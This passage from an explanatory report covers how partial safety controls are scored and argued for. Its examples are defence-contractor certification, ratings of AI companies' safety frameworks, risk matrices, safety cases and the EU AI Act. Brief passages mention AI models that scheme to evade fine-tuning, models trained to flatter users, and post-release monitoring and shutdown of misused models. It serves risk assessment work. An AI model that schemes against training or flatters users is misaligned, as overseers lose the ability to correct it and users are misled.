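The bank's limit on each sub-risk prevents developers from trading one risk against another, which is the usual concern about totals. The bank's estimate of 44 events doesn't hide the leaks if the figure of 30 appears next to it.

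Another objection is that numbers look more precise than they are. The assessor can address this by reporting a range. If the bank estimated 20 to 45 leaks a year, it would know that B fails, and the range would show how uncertain the size of the problem is. An assessor who can't justify even a wide range should use a grade or record that the evidence is missing. A pass or fail verdict doesn't remove the uncertainty, and a bare "pass" doesn't show whether the evidence for it is strong or weak.

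Readers may also take "partly met" to mean "good enough". Printing the verdict next to the grade, as in "partly met, fail", largely prevents this.

These replies all depend on keeping a limit alongside the grade or estimate, so the better arguments on each side support using both. The grade shows how much progress the developer has made, and the limit determines whether the system may run.

### Points and vetoes in the US defence scheme

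The US Defense Department combines the two in its scoring scheme for contractors, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Its middle level scores security requirements rather than process maturity, and all 110 requirements come from the NIST publication SP 800-171. According to *CMMC Level 2*, a page by the law firm McDermott, the scoring uses the same 110-point scale as a self-assessment method the department introduced in 2020.

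A contractor starts with 110 points and loses some for every requirement it doesn't meet. The deduction depends on what could happen if the requirement isn't met, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The last column shows the number of requirements in each of the regulation's categories.

| Points lost | Possible effect if the contractor doesn't meet the requirement | Requirements |
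|---|---|---|
| 5 | Significant exploitation of the network, or theft of sensitive information | 42 |
| 3 | A specific and confined effect on security | 14 |
| 1 | A limited or indirect effect on security | 51 |
| 3 or 5 | Depends on how much the contractor has done (login and encryption) | 2 |
| No score | The assessor can't complete the assessment without an up-to-date security plan | 1 |

A contractor with a security plan and nothing else would lose 313 points and score −203.

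The score alone doesn't decide the result. A contractor with unmet requirements can get a conditional status, but the eCFR sets three conditions. The contractor must score at least 80% of the maximum, which is 88 points. Each gap must cost only 1 point, except that the contractor may have encryption without the required federal validation, which costs 3. And none of the gaps may be on a list of six requirements, which includes the security plan, the control of external connections and the logging of physical access. The conditions produce some results that look strange at first:

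| The contractor's only gaps | Score | Conditional status? |
|---|---|---|
| 22 one-point gaps, none on the list of six | 88 | Yes |
| 23 one-point gaps, none on the list of six | 87 | No |
| Encryption without federal validation | 107 | Yes |
| A second proof of identity for remote and privileged users only | 107 | No |
| One five-point gap | 105 | No |
| No log of physical access | 109 | No |

One contractor can fail with 109 points while another passes with 88. This makes sense if the points measure how much work remains and the other conditions act as vetoes, so that no number of minor strengths can make up for certain gaps. The table also shows that partial credit can have different effects. A contractor with partial encryption can get conditional status, but one with no encryption can't. A contractor with a partial login control gets 2 more points than one with none, but the same result.

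Conditional status gives a contractor part credit for at most 180 days. During that time the department can award the contractor a contract, according to a 2025 rule in the Federal Register. The status expires unless a further assessment confirms by then that the contractor has closed the gaps. That assessment covers only the gaps, so it could miss a requirement that the contractor has since stopped meeting. However, a senior official must confirm continuing compliance after every assessment and once a year.

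The scheme is stricter at its other levels. At the lowest level, a contractor must meet every requirement and can't defer any. It needs a perfect score at the middle level before it can begin an assessment for the highest. A requirement still counts as met if the department has judged another measure equally effective and nothing relevant has changed since. It also counts as met if the contractor has a lasting exception and describes it in its security plan, along with any mitigations.

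The points' main weakness is that they are weights, not measurements of risk. Five one-point gaps lower the score as much as one five-point gap, but the regulation contains no claim that they are equally dangerous. An assessor who copied the scheme for AI systems should therefore not describe a score of 88 out of 110 as 80% safe.

The scheme is also under review. Alspach (2026), in *CMMC*, reports that the department has suspended a phase that would have required many contractors to get third-party assessments from 10 November 2026, and that self-assessments continue. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) describes complaints about the cost to smaller firms and a call from the department's chief information officer for less focus on assessments at a single point in time. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that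 the department's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps by late October.

### Scoring AI companies' safety frameworks

For frontier AI, the most detailed points scale comes from researchers at SaferAI. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which the researchers derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance.

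A framework scores 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. It gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 50% if it covers the subject reasonably well but with important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. The steps are smaller at the two ends because the researchers thought that telling absence from minimal presence required more precision than making distinctions in the middle. Firm commitments score higher than discretionary ones. One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the groups and another did it for governance, then two more checked everything for consistency. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

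The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers call their benchmark aspirational, so low scores are unsurprising. But a company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54% using only existing practices.

Some of the weakest results were on *risk tolerance*, the maximum risk a company is willing to accept, which is the closest thing in these frameworks to a pass mark. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. Several companies described the outcomes they wanted to prevent, and Meta scored 75% for doing so for each type of risk. But no company stated a tolerance that combined the severity of a harm with its probability, or set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to trick the model into ignoring its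 rules. A reviewer can therefore grade how well a company describes a partial safeguard, but has no limit for judging whether the safeguard is enough.

The scores also measure what companies have written rather than what they do. The researchers acknowledge that a company could set its danger thresholds far too high and still score well for having them. Rankings depend heavily on the choice of criteria. Meta scored 21% here and Google DeepMind 20%, but another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI had contributed to the framework of G42, which came third. At least one score is already out of date, because Anthropic released a new version of its framework in February 2026.

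### How an average hides a zero

NVIDIA and xAI both scored 16% overall in SaferAI's evaluation, but xAI's scores were less even. NVIDIA's scores for the four groups ranged from 11% to 23%, while xAI scored 22%, 21% and 16% on three groups and only 5% on treating risks. Within that last group, xAI scored 0% on containment, the measures that prevent model theft. Its framework stated only that the company had implemented appropriate security standards. This zero matters more than its weight in the average suggests, because a thief could run the model without the company's filters.

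An assessor can avoid such results by combining scores in a way that matches how the controls work:

- If a system needs every one of several protections, the lowest score is the most informative.
- If any one of them would be enough, the assessor should use the highest. SaferAI's researchers did this for some criteria that a company could satisfy in more than one way.
- If the harms add up, as the bank's do, the assessor should add the residual risks and not average the controls.

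The bank's average effectiveness across its three sub-risks is (90% + 0% + 67%) ÷ 3, or 52%. This average can make the assistant look acceptable even though it fails because of the 0%. The lowest score makes the failure clear, but it would stay at 0% however much the bank improved the other two controls. Reporting both scores shows the failure as well as any progress on the other controls.

### How a risk matrix misranks risks

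A *risk matrix* turns rough estimates into grades. The assessor grades the likelihood and severity of each risk, then looks up the combination in a grid or multiplies the two grades. This is quick, and it can separate very large risks from very small ones when nobody has good figures. The problem is that each grade covers a wide range of values.

Suppose likelihood is grade 1 below 10 events a year, grade 2 from 10 to 99 and grade 3 from 100. Severity is grade 1 for an average loss below £1,000, grade 2 from £1,000 to £9,999 and grade 3 from £10,000. The bank compares two invented kinds of error:

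| Error | Events a year | Average loss | Matrix score | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate payments | 11 | £1,100 | 2 × 2 = 4 | £12,100 |
| Payments to the wrong business | 9 | £9,900 | 1 × 2 = 2 | £89,100 |

The payments to the wrong business cost the bank over seven times as much but get half the score. A bank that fixed the highest-scoring risk first would start with the less costly one.

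The bands distort the credit for partial controls in the same way. A control that cut duplicate payments from 95 to 12 a year would remove 87% of the risk without changing the score, because both numbers fall in grade 2. Another control that cut them from 11 to 9 would remove only 18% of the risk but halve the score. Narrower bands make these errors smaller but don't eliminate them.

Multiplying more graded factors together doesn't help. NVIDIA's framework defines risk as likelihood times severity times observability, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. If an assessor enters broad grades for these factors instead of measured quantities, the third factor adds another place where a small change can cross a grade boundary. An assessor who has the underlying figures should use them to rank risks and give credit for controls, and use the matrix only to present the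 results.

### Work aimed at the score

Once a score has consequences, people work on whatever raises it. A defence contractor with 87 points and 23 minor gaps needs one more point for conditional status. Closing any of the gaps would earn that point, so the contractor has every reason to choose the cheapest. The vetoes and the 180-day limit limit the harm, because the contractor can't leave a serious gap open and must close the rest soon afterwards. The bank's points scale has no such protection. A control that stops one leak in 30 earns 2 points, the same as masking.

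Pass-or-fail scoring doesn't prevent this, because a pass mark is also a target. Homewood and colleagues discuss companies that delay a model's release until a reviewer finds them compliant. The delay gives a company a strong reason to fix problems, but also a reason to fix them hastily and inadequately. Homewood and colleagues still include such delays, for a limited number of key areas, in their two more demanding packages.

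Companies that choose when to have a review may also wait until they expect a good result. If reviews happen on regular dates, staff may change their habits just before the reviewer arrives and change them back afterwards, which Homewood and colleagues call "review-time behavior". They suggest that tying a review to a model's release could make this behavior useful, since staff would then be most careful when the risk is greatest.

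Public ratings give companies particular credit for promises. In SaferAI's evaluation, a company can raise its score by writing a stronger commitment, whether or not it follows through. The researchers cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document on a model's tests and limits, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results.

The best defence is to score something that is hard to improve without reducing harm. Testers who measure how many leaks remain are harder to satisfy than a reviewer who checks that a leak control exists. Random samples and repeat tests after a pass also help with any scoring scale.

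It is less clear whether part credit speeds up or delays complete fixes. Credit may encourage a developer who would otherwise think a pass is out of reach, and a list of remaining gaps makes the rest of the work easier to plan. But a developer who can already sell the product has less reason to hurry. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees tended to perform better when they expected an audit. That supports holding reviews but doesn't show which scale the reviewers should use.

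The US defence scheme could provide a more direct test. Inside Cybersecurity describes the option to defer some requirements as new in the revised scheme, CMMC 2.0. Researchers could compare how quickly contractors close gaps they may defer with how quickly they close similar gaps they may not defer. They would have to account for the rule letting contractors defer mostly minor gaps, which may be easier to close anyway.

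Without such a comparison, an assessor shouldn't assume that part credit has either effect, but can set a deadline to limit the possible harm. The bank could grade leaks as "partly met" when it installs masking, then return the grade to "not met" after 180 days unless leaks have fallen to a rate of 10 a year. The assistant would still fail its goal while the grade is "partly met".

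## Using a partial control in a safety case with a yes-or-no claim

Grades and estimates show how much risk is left, but the person at the bank who approves the assistant also needs a reason to believe them. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, as Feakins and colleagues recount, and they have since spread to aircraft, cars and healthcare. The conclusion is normally yes or no, so a developer has to fit partial controls into an argument that doesn't allow a partial answer.

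When a harm is rare, developers need an argument as well as tests, because testing alone takes too long, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*. If a system has run for some time without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance it will run as long again without failing is only about 50%. To demonstrate by testing alone that an airliner fails catastrophically less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about 115,000 years. Instead, they combine shorter tests with reasons to believe that the design has few serious faults.

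### From the top claim down to the evidence

The *top claim* is the statement the developer wants others to accept, such as "the bank's assistant meets its goal." The developer breaks it into *sub-claims*, and breaks those down further until evidence can support each one directly. Each step needs a reason why the smaller claims are enough to support the larger one. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) introduced a method of the same name for building and judging safety cases, in which the developer states this reason as a *side-claim*. The table sets out the bank's case in this form.

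| Part of the case | Statement | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | At most 20 serious events a year, and at most 10 of each kind | All the parts below | False |
| Sub-claim A | At most 10 mistaken payments | Trial of the confirmation step | Supported |
| Sub-claim B | At most 10 leaks | None, and the bank expects 30 | False |
| Sub-claim C | At most 10 frauds | Tests of the filter with fixed attacks only | Unsupported |
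| Sub-claim on the total | At most 20 events | The estimate is 44 | False |
| Side-claim | A, B and C are the only kinds of serious event | Nobody has looked for harm from intended behaviour | Unsupported |

The confirmation step is a partial control, but it fully supports sub-claim A because 4 mistaken payments a year are within the limit of 10. If the sub-claim were that the assistant never makes a mistaken payment, it would be false, even with the same step and the same trial. A partial control therefore gets full credit or none, depending on how the developer words the sub-claim.

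Even full credit for the step doesn't help the top claim. Assurance 2.0 treats every step of the argument as a deduction in which all the sub-claims and the side-claim must hold, so one unsupported sub-claim leaves the top claim unsupported. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer this to an argument whose sub-claims only suggest the conclusion, because the gap between the sub-claims and the conclusion could hide a danger.

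Some evidence deserves more weight than other evidence. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend is the ratio of how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true to how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose a week of fixed attacks on the bank's filter would produce no successes 95% of the time if the filter were adequate and 60% of the time if it weren't. The ratio is about 1.6, so a week without a successful attack would raise the bank's confidence in the filter from 50% to only 61%. Testers who adapt their attacks might fail 90% of the time against an adequate filter and 10% of the time against an inadequate one. If they failed, confidence would rise from 50% to 90%.

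### Reasons to doubt a step

A *defeater* is a reason to doubt some part of the argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish three types, which the bank might meet in its claim about mistaken payments:

- A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim itself. The bank's records might contain 15 mistaken payments from last year.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. The people in the trial might have been bank staff, who read payment screens more carefully than customers do.
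- An undercutting defeater attacks the link between evidence and claim. Real customers might have taken part, but known that some requests would be wrong.

The developer has to investigate each defeater. If the developer refutes it, the claim stands. If a general doubt is justified, or if nobody can settle it, the claim becomes unsupported. If the defeater is the exact opposite of the claim and is true, the claim is false. In the last two cases, the top claim also loses its support. A doubt about the trial could therefore remove all credit for the confirmation step, even though the step works as well as before.

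A developer could report progress as the number of defeaters resolved out of the number found, a score described in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024). But a score of 7 out of 8 is not very reassuring if the unresolved defeater is the bank's 30 leaks.

### Why seven components need 99.3% confidence each

Barrett and colleagues tried to measure confidence in a safety case about cyber misuse. They started from a published template whose top claim is that deploying an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Its two sub-claims are that the system would not help attackers with conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel ones. Nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on monitoring after release.

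The team extended this part of the argument with invented details. It supposed that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within 7 days, and that no new type of attack had caused over $1 billion of damage in the 7 days after its detection. This response is a partial control because it limits the damage from a novel attack without preventing it. Strictly, it can't support a claim of "no risk", however well it works.

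The 7-day claim depends on three sub-claims: monitoring detects the attack within 1 day, the developer revises the safety case within 5 days, and the system goes offline within 1 more day. Each has its own evidence and a side-claim about whether that evidence is suitable. With a further side-claim, that the three steps follow one another without delay, there are seven components. The team gave them illustrative confidence levels:

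| Sub-claim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within 1 day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Revision within 5 days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Offline within 1 day | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| No delay between the steps | – | 80% | 80% |

The *product method* multiplies all the confidence figures: 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.80 = 0.17, or 17% confidence in the 7-day claim. The *sum of doubts* method adds up the doubts (100% minus each confidence) and subtracts the total from 100%. The seven doubts are 40, 20, 10, 10, 20, 30 and 20 percentage points, which add up to 150, so the result is −50%, which the team rounds up to zero.

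Barrett and colleagues then asked how much confidence each component would need for the 7-day claim to reach 95%. If all seven have the same confidence *p*, the two methods give:

product: *p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* = 0.95^(1/7) = 0.9927

sum of doubts: 1 − 7(1 − *p*) = 0.95, so *p* = 1 − 0.05/7 = 0.9929

Both answers are about 99.3%. A complete safety case has many more components, and the same formulas show what happens as it grows:

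| Number of components | Overall confidence if each has 95% (product) | The same (sum of doubts) | Confidence each needs for 95% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 70% | 65% | 99.3% |
| 20 | 36% | 0% | About 99.75% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0% | 99.95% |

Barrett and colleagues expect such levels to be extremely difficult to reach, especially for judgments about the future. They add that even 95% may be too low for the most serious harms.

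It is also unclear who could supply trustworthy figures. Without access to human experts, the team asked 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, how likely each of eight defeaters in the template was to prove justified. The copies could revise their answers over several rounds after seeing a summary of the group's answers. Seven of the average estimates were between 62% and 73%. The eighth, for models that scheme to get round fine-tuning, was 19%. Ten repeat runs gave similar results, which suggests the method is repeatable. This isn't evidence that the estimates are accurate, because copies of one model share its mistakes.

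### Confidence in an argument and the probability of harm

A percentage in a safety case can mean either the probability of harm, which is part of the developer's claim, or an assessor's confidence in the argument for that claim. Barrett and colleagues compare this confidence to trust in a weather forecaster. If the forecaster's predictions of sunny days have been right 19 times out of 20, we can be 95% confident in the next one.

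Whether customers stop 18 of 20 mistakes or 180 of 200 in the bank's trial, the estimated effectiveness is 90%, and the bank expects 4 mistaken payments a year. It would exceed its limit of 10 only if customers missed more than a quarter of the 40 mistakes. If the bank starts by treating every miss rate as equally likely, the small trial makes it about 93% confident that the true miss rate is below a quarter. The large trial raises that confidence to over 99.99% but doesn't prevent any mistaken payments.

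A larger trial also cannot remove every doubt. If the bank is only 80% confident that customers behave in daily life as they did in the trial, its confidence in the sub-claim will stay near 80% no matter how many requests it tests.

Doubt about the argument also adds to the probability of harm. Suppose a developer claims that the chance of a catastrophe this year is 1%, and an assessor has 90% confidence in the argument. If the chance would be 5% when the argument is wrong, the overall chance is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%. If the chance would instead be 50% when the argument is wrong, the overall chance is 5.9%, mostly because of the possibility that the argument is wrong.

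### How far the 99.3% result applies

The product method assumes that the components are independent, and Barrett and colleagues doubt that theirs are. The same staff and budget might support detection, revision and shutdown, and the decision to shut down would depend on what monitoring had found. If components tend to be false together, multiplying gives too low a figure for overall confidence. In the extreme case, where seven components with 95% confidence each are either all true or all false, overall confidence is 95%, not the 70% that multiplying gives. They list independence as an assumption of both methods, but subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gives a valid lower limit on overall confidence even when the doubts are related.

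Both methods also assume that the claim needs every component and that all components are equally important. As a result, a developer who adds a sub-claim to make the argument more thorough will usually get a lower score. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors correct for this by hand, but Barrett and colleagues point out that these corrections are subjective and make assessments hard to compare.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, now choose the calculation to suit how the developer has divided the claim, and no longer recommend either method for general use. Where sub-claims cover separate hazards, they weight the confidence in each by that hazard's share of the total concern. For example, if three hazards account for 60%, 30% and 10% of the concern, and confidence in their sub-claims is 90%, 95% and 80%, the weighted average is 90.5%. Multiplying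 this by 99% confidence in the side-claim gives 89.6%, whereas multiplying all four confidences together would give 68%.

The weighted average suits a case where only one of the hazards will arise and nobody knows which, but the bank needs all its limits to hold in the same year. If it had 95% confidence in its claim about payments, none in its claim about leaks and 60% in its claim about frauds, the average weighted by events would be 56%, although the top claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby guard against such results by checking the logic of the argument before calculating confidence.

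They still consider the older methods appropriate for some arguments, and they discuss the 7-day fragment as an example of sub-claims that build on one another. Detection, revision and shutdown must all succeed, so high confidence in one can't compensate for doubt about another. The 99.3% result is a reasonable warning about chains of this kind, but it doesn't show that every safety case needs such confidence in every part.

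Many specialists distrust any such calculation. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 practitioners. Barrett and colleagues report that 13 of the 19 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. Graydon and Holloway had earlier examined 12 proposed methods and got implausible results from all of them by making small changes to the inventors' own examples.

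Comparing the confidence estimates is safer than relying on their exact values. In the 7-day fragment, one defeater is evidence that past attacks went unnoticed for weeks, and another is evidence that managers under pressure ignore shutdown procedures. Barrett and colleagues estimate that refuting the first would raise confidence from 17% to 25%, while refuting the second would raise it only to 20%. The developer can use this difference to decide which to investigate first without assuming that 17% is exactly right.

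### Repairing a claim that is too strong

When a partial control can't support the claim above it, the simplest fix is to narrow the claim to the sub-risks that the control covers. The bank could claim only that mistaken payments stay within their limit, which its evidence supports. But if the assistant still handles private data, customers will suffer 30 leaks a year, so the narrower claim can't justify releasing the assistant. The bank would have to restrict the assistant to match that claim and also deal with frauds.

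If the sub-claim changes, the top claim has to change too. In their checklist of defeaters, Barrett and colleagues warn against using a word such as "uplift" (the help a model gives an attacker) in a stricter sense in the top claim than in the claims below it. A developer who did this might show that a model gives amateurs no useful help, then conclude that it gives no one any help.

Another fix is to put a numerical limit in the claim. Barrett and colleagues suggest replacing "no unacceptable cyber risk" with a maximum probability that misuse causes more than a stated amount of damage or number of deaths. A control that halves the risk can then support the claim by lowering the calculated residual risk. Bloomfield and Rushby call this *internal* assessment, because the probability is part of the claim and the argument must justify it. Barrett and colleagues think people could have more confidence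 in such a claim than in a claim of no risk, but they haven't built that version of their case.

The number in the claim should be the pass mark, even if the evidence supports a different number more strongly. Suppose the bank had 60% confidence that frauds would stay at or below 10 a year, and 95% confidence that they would stay at or below 15. It could claim 15 with more confidence, but that would not show that the assistant had met its goal of 10 or fewer.

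A developer can also keep the claim and add a different line of argument for it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a claim that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing gives 95% confidence, and analyzing the code without running it gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10% = 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%. By contrast, adding another necessary sub-claim lowers confidence, as in the 7-day fragment.

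The gain from a second line of argument depends on its independence from the first. With only 90% confidence in the side-claim that the two lines are diverse enough, Bloomfield and Rushby get an overall confidence of 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. If the doubt concerns only independence, an assessor can keep the 95%, since a second line that adds nothing doesn't weaken the first. The uncertainty is greater at lower levels of confidence, where two lines with 49% each could together give anything from 49% to 98%.

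Adding a second argument for a claim is also different from adding a second control. If the bank supported its claim about payments with records from an older payment app as well as a trial, it would have more reason to expect 4 mistaken payments, but it would still expect 4. A second confirmation step might reduce that number, and the bank would need separate evidence for that step.

### Accepting a residual doubt

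Some doubts remain after all of this, and the developer can record them openly with reasons for accepting them. The bank's uncertainty about whether customers will keep reading the screen is one such *residual doubt*, whereas the 4 mistaken payments it expects are residual risk. The 30 leaks can't be a residual doubt, because the bank already expects them and they exceed the limit.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, the technical report that Barrett and colleagues applied, argue that no single measure can capture confidence, so they examine the positive case, the challenges to it and the doubts that remain. A related abstract, *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0*, describes a system that can tolerate two faults, which should be enough for any expected mission. More than two might still occur, so the developer considers the likelihood and consequences.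 Bloomfield and Rushby accept such a doubt in a finished argument only if the developer has shown that its risk is negligible. The number of doubts also matters, because hundreds of minor warnings from a code checker may add up to a serious risk when ten would not.

Suppose less attentive customers caused 4 more mistaken payments a year. There would then be 8, still within the limit of 10 for such payments, so the bank could accept the doubt for that sub-claim. But the plan that would leave 18 events in total would then leave 22, above the limit of 20, so the bank couldn't accept the same doubt there without further work.

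Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual doubts by whether they concern the logic of a step, the evidence, or the soundness of a valid step in its actual context. Barrett and colleagues tentatively add doubts about conditions outside the developer's control, such as a change in who attacks the system.

Barrett and colleagues find that Assurance 2.0 requires a risk assessment for each residual doubt but provides no method for doing one. In their example, a developer relies on monitoring because nobody can foresee novel attacks, and then doubts whether monitoring would detect them in time. To accept that doubt, the developer must estimate the likelihood and severity of attacks that are unknown by definition. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, so that the argument depends less on foreseeing each danger. Feakins and colleagues argue that an ordinary risk assessment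 would break down if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, because the severity would appear to be infinite.

### Who owns the remaining risk

Somebody also has to decide whether to accept the residual risk or spend more to reduce it. In safety engineering, this person is the *risk owner*. Feakins and colleagues want frontier AI developers to adopt this practice and to document everything they did about a risk before accepting it.

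One example is a model that might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some relevant information gets into the training data, which are too large for the developer to remove it all. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Because this works imperfectly, the developer adds deliberative alignment, the technique that OpenAI and Apollo Research tested against scheming. Training on human feedback can also make a model more likely to flatter its users, and the risk owner may decide to accept that side effect.

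The example shows why each control is there and what risk it leaves for the next one to address. But it contains no figures, so a risk owner couldn't use it to judge how much danger remains or whether another control would be worth adding. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI lacks the standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements. A company's risk owner may therefore have to set the limit as well as decide whether the model meets it.

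Feakins and colleagues also object to safety cases that cover only the moment of release. Aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not merely because they didn't crash in tests. By the same reasoning, a developer who adds a filter just before release should explain which earlier choices made it necessary and who will check it afterwards.

### When the conclusion comes first

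The most serious criticism of safety cases is that their writers start from the conclusion that a system is safe, then look for support. The best-known evidence is the loss of the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 over Afghanistan in 2006, the subject of Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The aircraft's safety case had taken nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

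The Review called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks from a hot-air duct and from a modification for refuelling in flight, and that the loss of the aircraft "would have been avoided". Those involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

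The Review's explanation, as summarised in Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, was that the task was to demonstrate that the aircraft was safe, not to look for gaps. The Review observed that the space shuttle Challenger and the Piper Alpha oil platform could also have seemed safe the day before their disasters, judging by past incidents alone. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and Safety Cases*, lists "prior assumptions of safety" and audits that checked only process among the faults of the military system. The Review recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", but Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea.

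AI developers have the same incentive to find their own systems safe. Barrett and colleagues describe how a team might test a model's hacking ability on unusually difficult tasks, then treat the model's failures as evidence that it can't do harm. A team could also make a partial control look more effective than it is by testing it only against attacks it was likely to stop.

In a 2025 article, Ryan Greenblatt argued that AI companies should publish risk reports instead of safety cases, partly because safety cases make developers reason worse. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is meant to gather evidence about risk throughout development. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson defends safety cases against an earlier critic, Nancy Leveson. He says her paper focuses too much on Nimrod and that published data, for example from the North Sea, do not support her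 criticism. Nimrod is strong evidence that a long and expensive safety case can miss fatal dangers, but one failure can't establish how often this happens.

Barrett and colleagues accept that developers will argue for their own systems, and propose to balance them with people whose job is to find flaws. The developer's team challenges its own argument first, followed by colleagues outside the team and then independent reviewers. After each round, the developer revises the case or the system. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, in which neither lawyer needs to be impartial. They cite an American missile defence system for which outside reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch, partly because the reviewers had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

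In court, both sides have access to the evidence and the judge depends on neither, whereas an AI developer may choose and pay its own assessor. Challengers of a partial control should therefore be able to run their own tests and publish the defeaters they find, including those the developer has decided to accept. At the bank, they could start with the side-claim that A, B and C are the only kinds of serious harm, because no test of the confirmation step or the filter would reveal a kind that had been left out.

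## Checking conformity with European AI law

A company either may or may not put its product on the market, even if its safety case only partly convinces readers. A *conformity assessment* is the procedure for deciding whether a product meets the requirements of a law. The EU's AI Act requires one before a company sells a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job or loan applicants. For most of the high-risk uses on the Act's list, the *provider* (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) does the assessment itself. An outside organisation takes part in assessing some biometric systems and many products, such as medical devices, that already needed an outside check.

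An assistant that pays bills and answers questions about past transactions would probably not count as high-risk. For this example, suppose it does and the bank is its provider. The bank compares each estimate with its limit and finds the payments and frauds acceptable, but not the leaks or the total. That is enough to fail the Act's risk management requirement, and a provider that fails any requirement can't declare conformity.

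If the bank carried out the plan that leaves 18 events, and met every other requirement, it could sign the declaration. Its assistant would then carry the same CE mark as a rival that causes 2 events a year. The mark also doesn't prove that the risk is acceptable. Under Article 82 of the Act, authorities can order a provider to act if its system complies but still presents a risk.

### What a partial control earns under Article 9

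Article 9 of the Act, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, sets out the risk management requirement. It contains several tests, and a partial control can pass one and fail another.

| Clause | What the provider must do | What a partial control earns |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 3 | Deal with risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce | No credit, but it is evidence that the risk is one of these |
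| Paragraph 5, opening | Bring the residual risk to an acceptable level for each hazard and overall | Credit for the risk it removes, but a pass only if the rest is acceptable |
| Paragraph 5(a) | Eliminate or reduce risks by design as far as technically feasible | A pass only if no feasible design would reduce the risk further |
| Paragraph 5(b) | Where appropriate, control the risks that can't be eliminated | Credit, since this clause assumes that some risk will remain |
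| Paragraph 5(c) | Inform the organisations that use the system and, where appropriate, train them | Credit that depends on what those people already know |
| Paragraph 8 | Test before sale, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand | Credit only if the results meet the threshold |

The provider first has to identify the risks. Paragraph 2 separates the risks of using the system as intended from those of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which would include the frauds. It requires measures against only the first group. The bank would be unwise to rely on reading this as a duty to estimate frauds without controlling them, because paragraph 5(a) covers all the risks identified and evaluated under paragraph 2.

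The bank's own limits follow the double test at the start of paragraph 5, but the Act gives no figure for an acceptable risk. Masking account numbers would halve the leaks, but the leaks and the total would both stay above the bank's limits, so the bank would be no closer to a declaration.

Point (a) is harder to satisfy. Suppose masking had instead cut the leaks to 9, within the limit of 10. The residual risk from leaks would be acceptable, but the bank could reduce the leaks further by keeping each customer's data in a separate store. The bank knows how to make this design change, and the clause doesn't mention cost, so on a literal reading the bank fails point (a) until it makes the change.

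Point (b) applies only "where appropriate", which gives the bank more room to refuse an expensive measure such as a human check on every reply. Providers therefore have a reason to describe a costly measure as an added control rather than as part of the design. Article 9 doesn't define the boundary between the two, and the confirmation step could count as either. An assessor should therefore ask why the provider classified each rejected measure as it did.

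Controls can also interfere with each other. Under paragraph 4, the provider has to consider how the Act's requirements interact. For instance, the Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, but private data can also leak from logs of customers' conversations. Any such leaks would reduce the credit for masking.

Suppose the bank decides before testing that the confirmation step passes if the 95% confidence interval for the share of mistakes customers miss stays below 25%, the share at which mistaken payments would reach their limit. Customers stopped 90% of the mistakes in both trials, but the step passes only on the trial with 200 requests. It fails on the trial with 20 because the interval reaches 32%. Without a threshold set beforehand, the bank could have reported the 90% from either trial.

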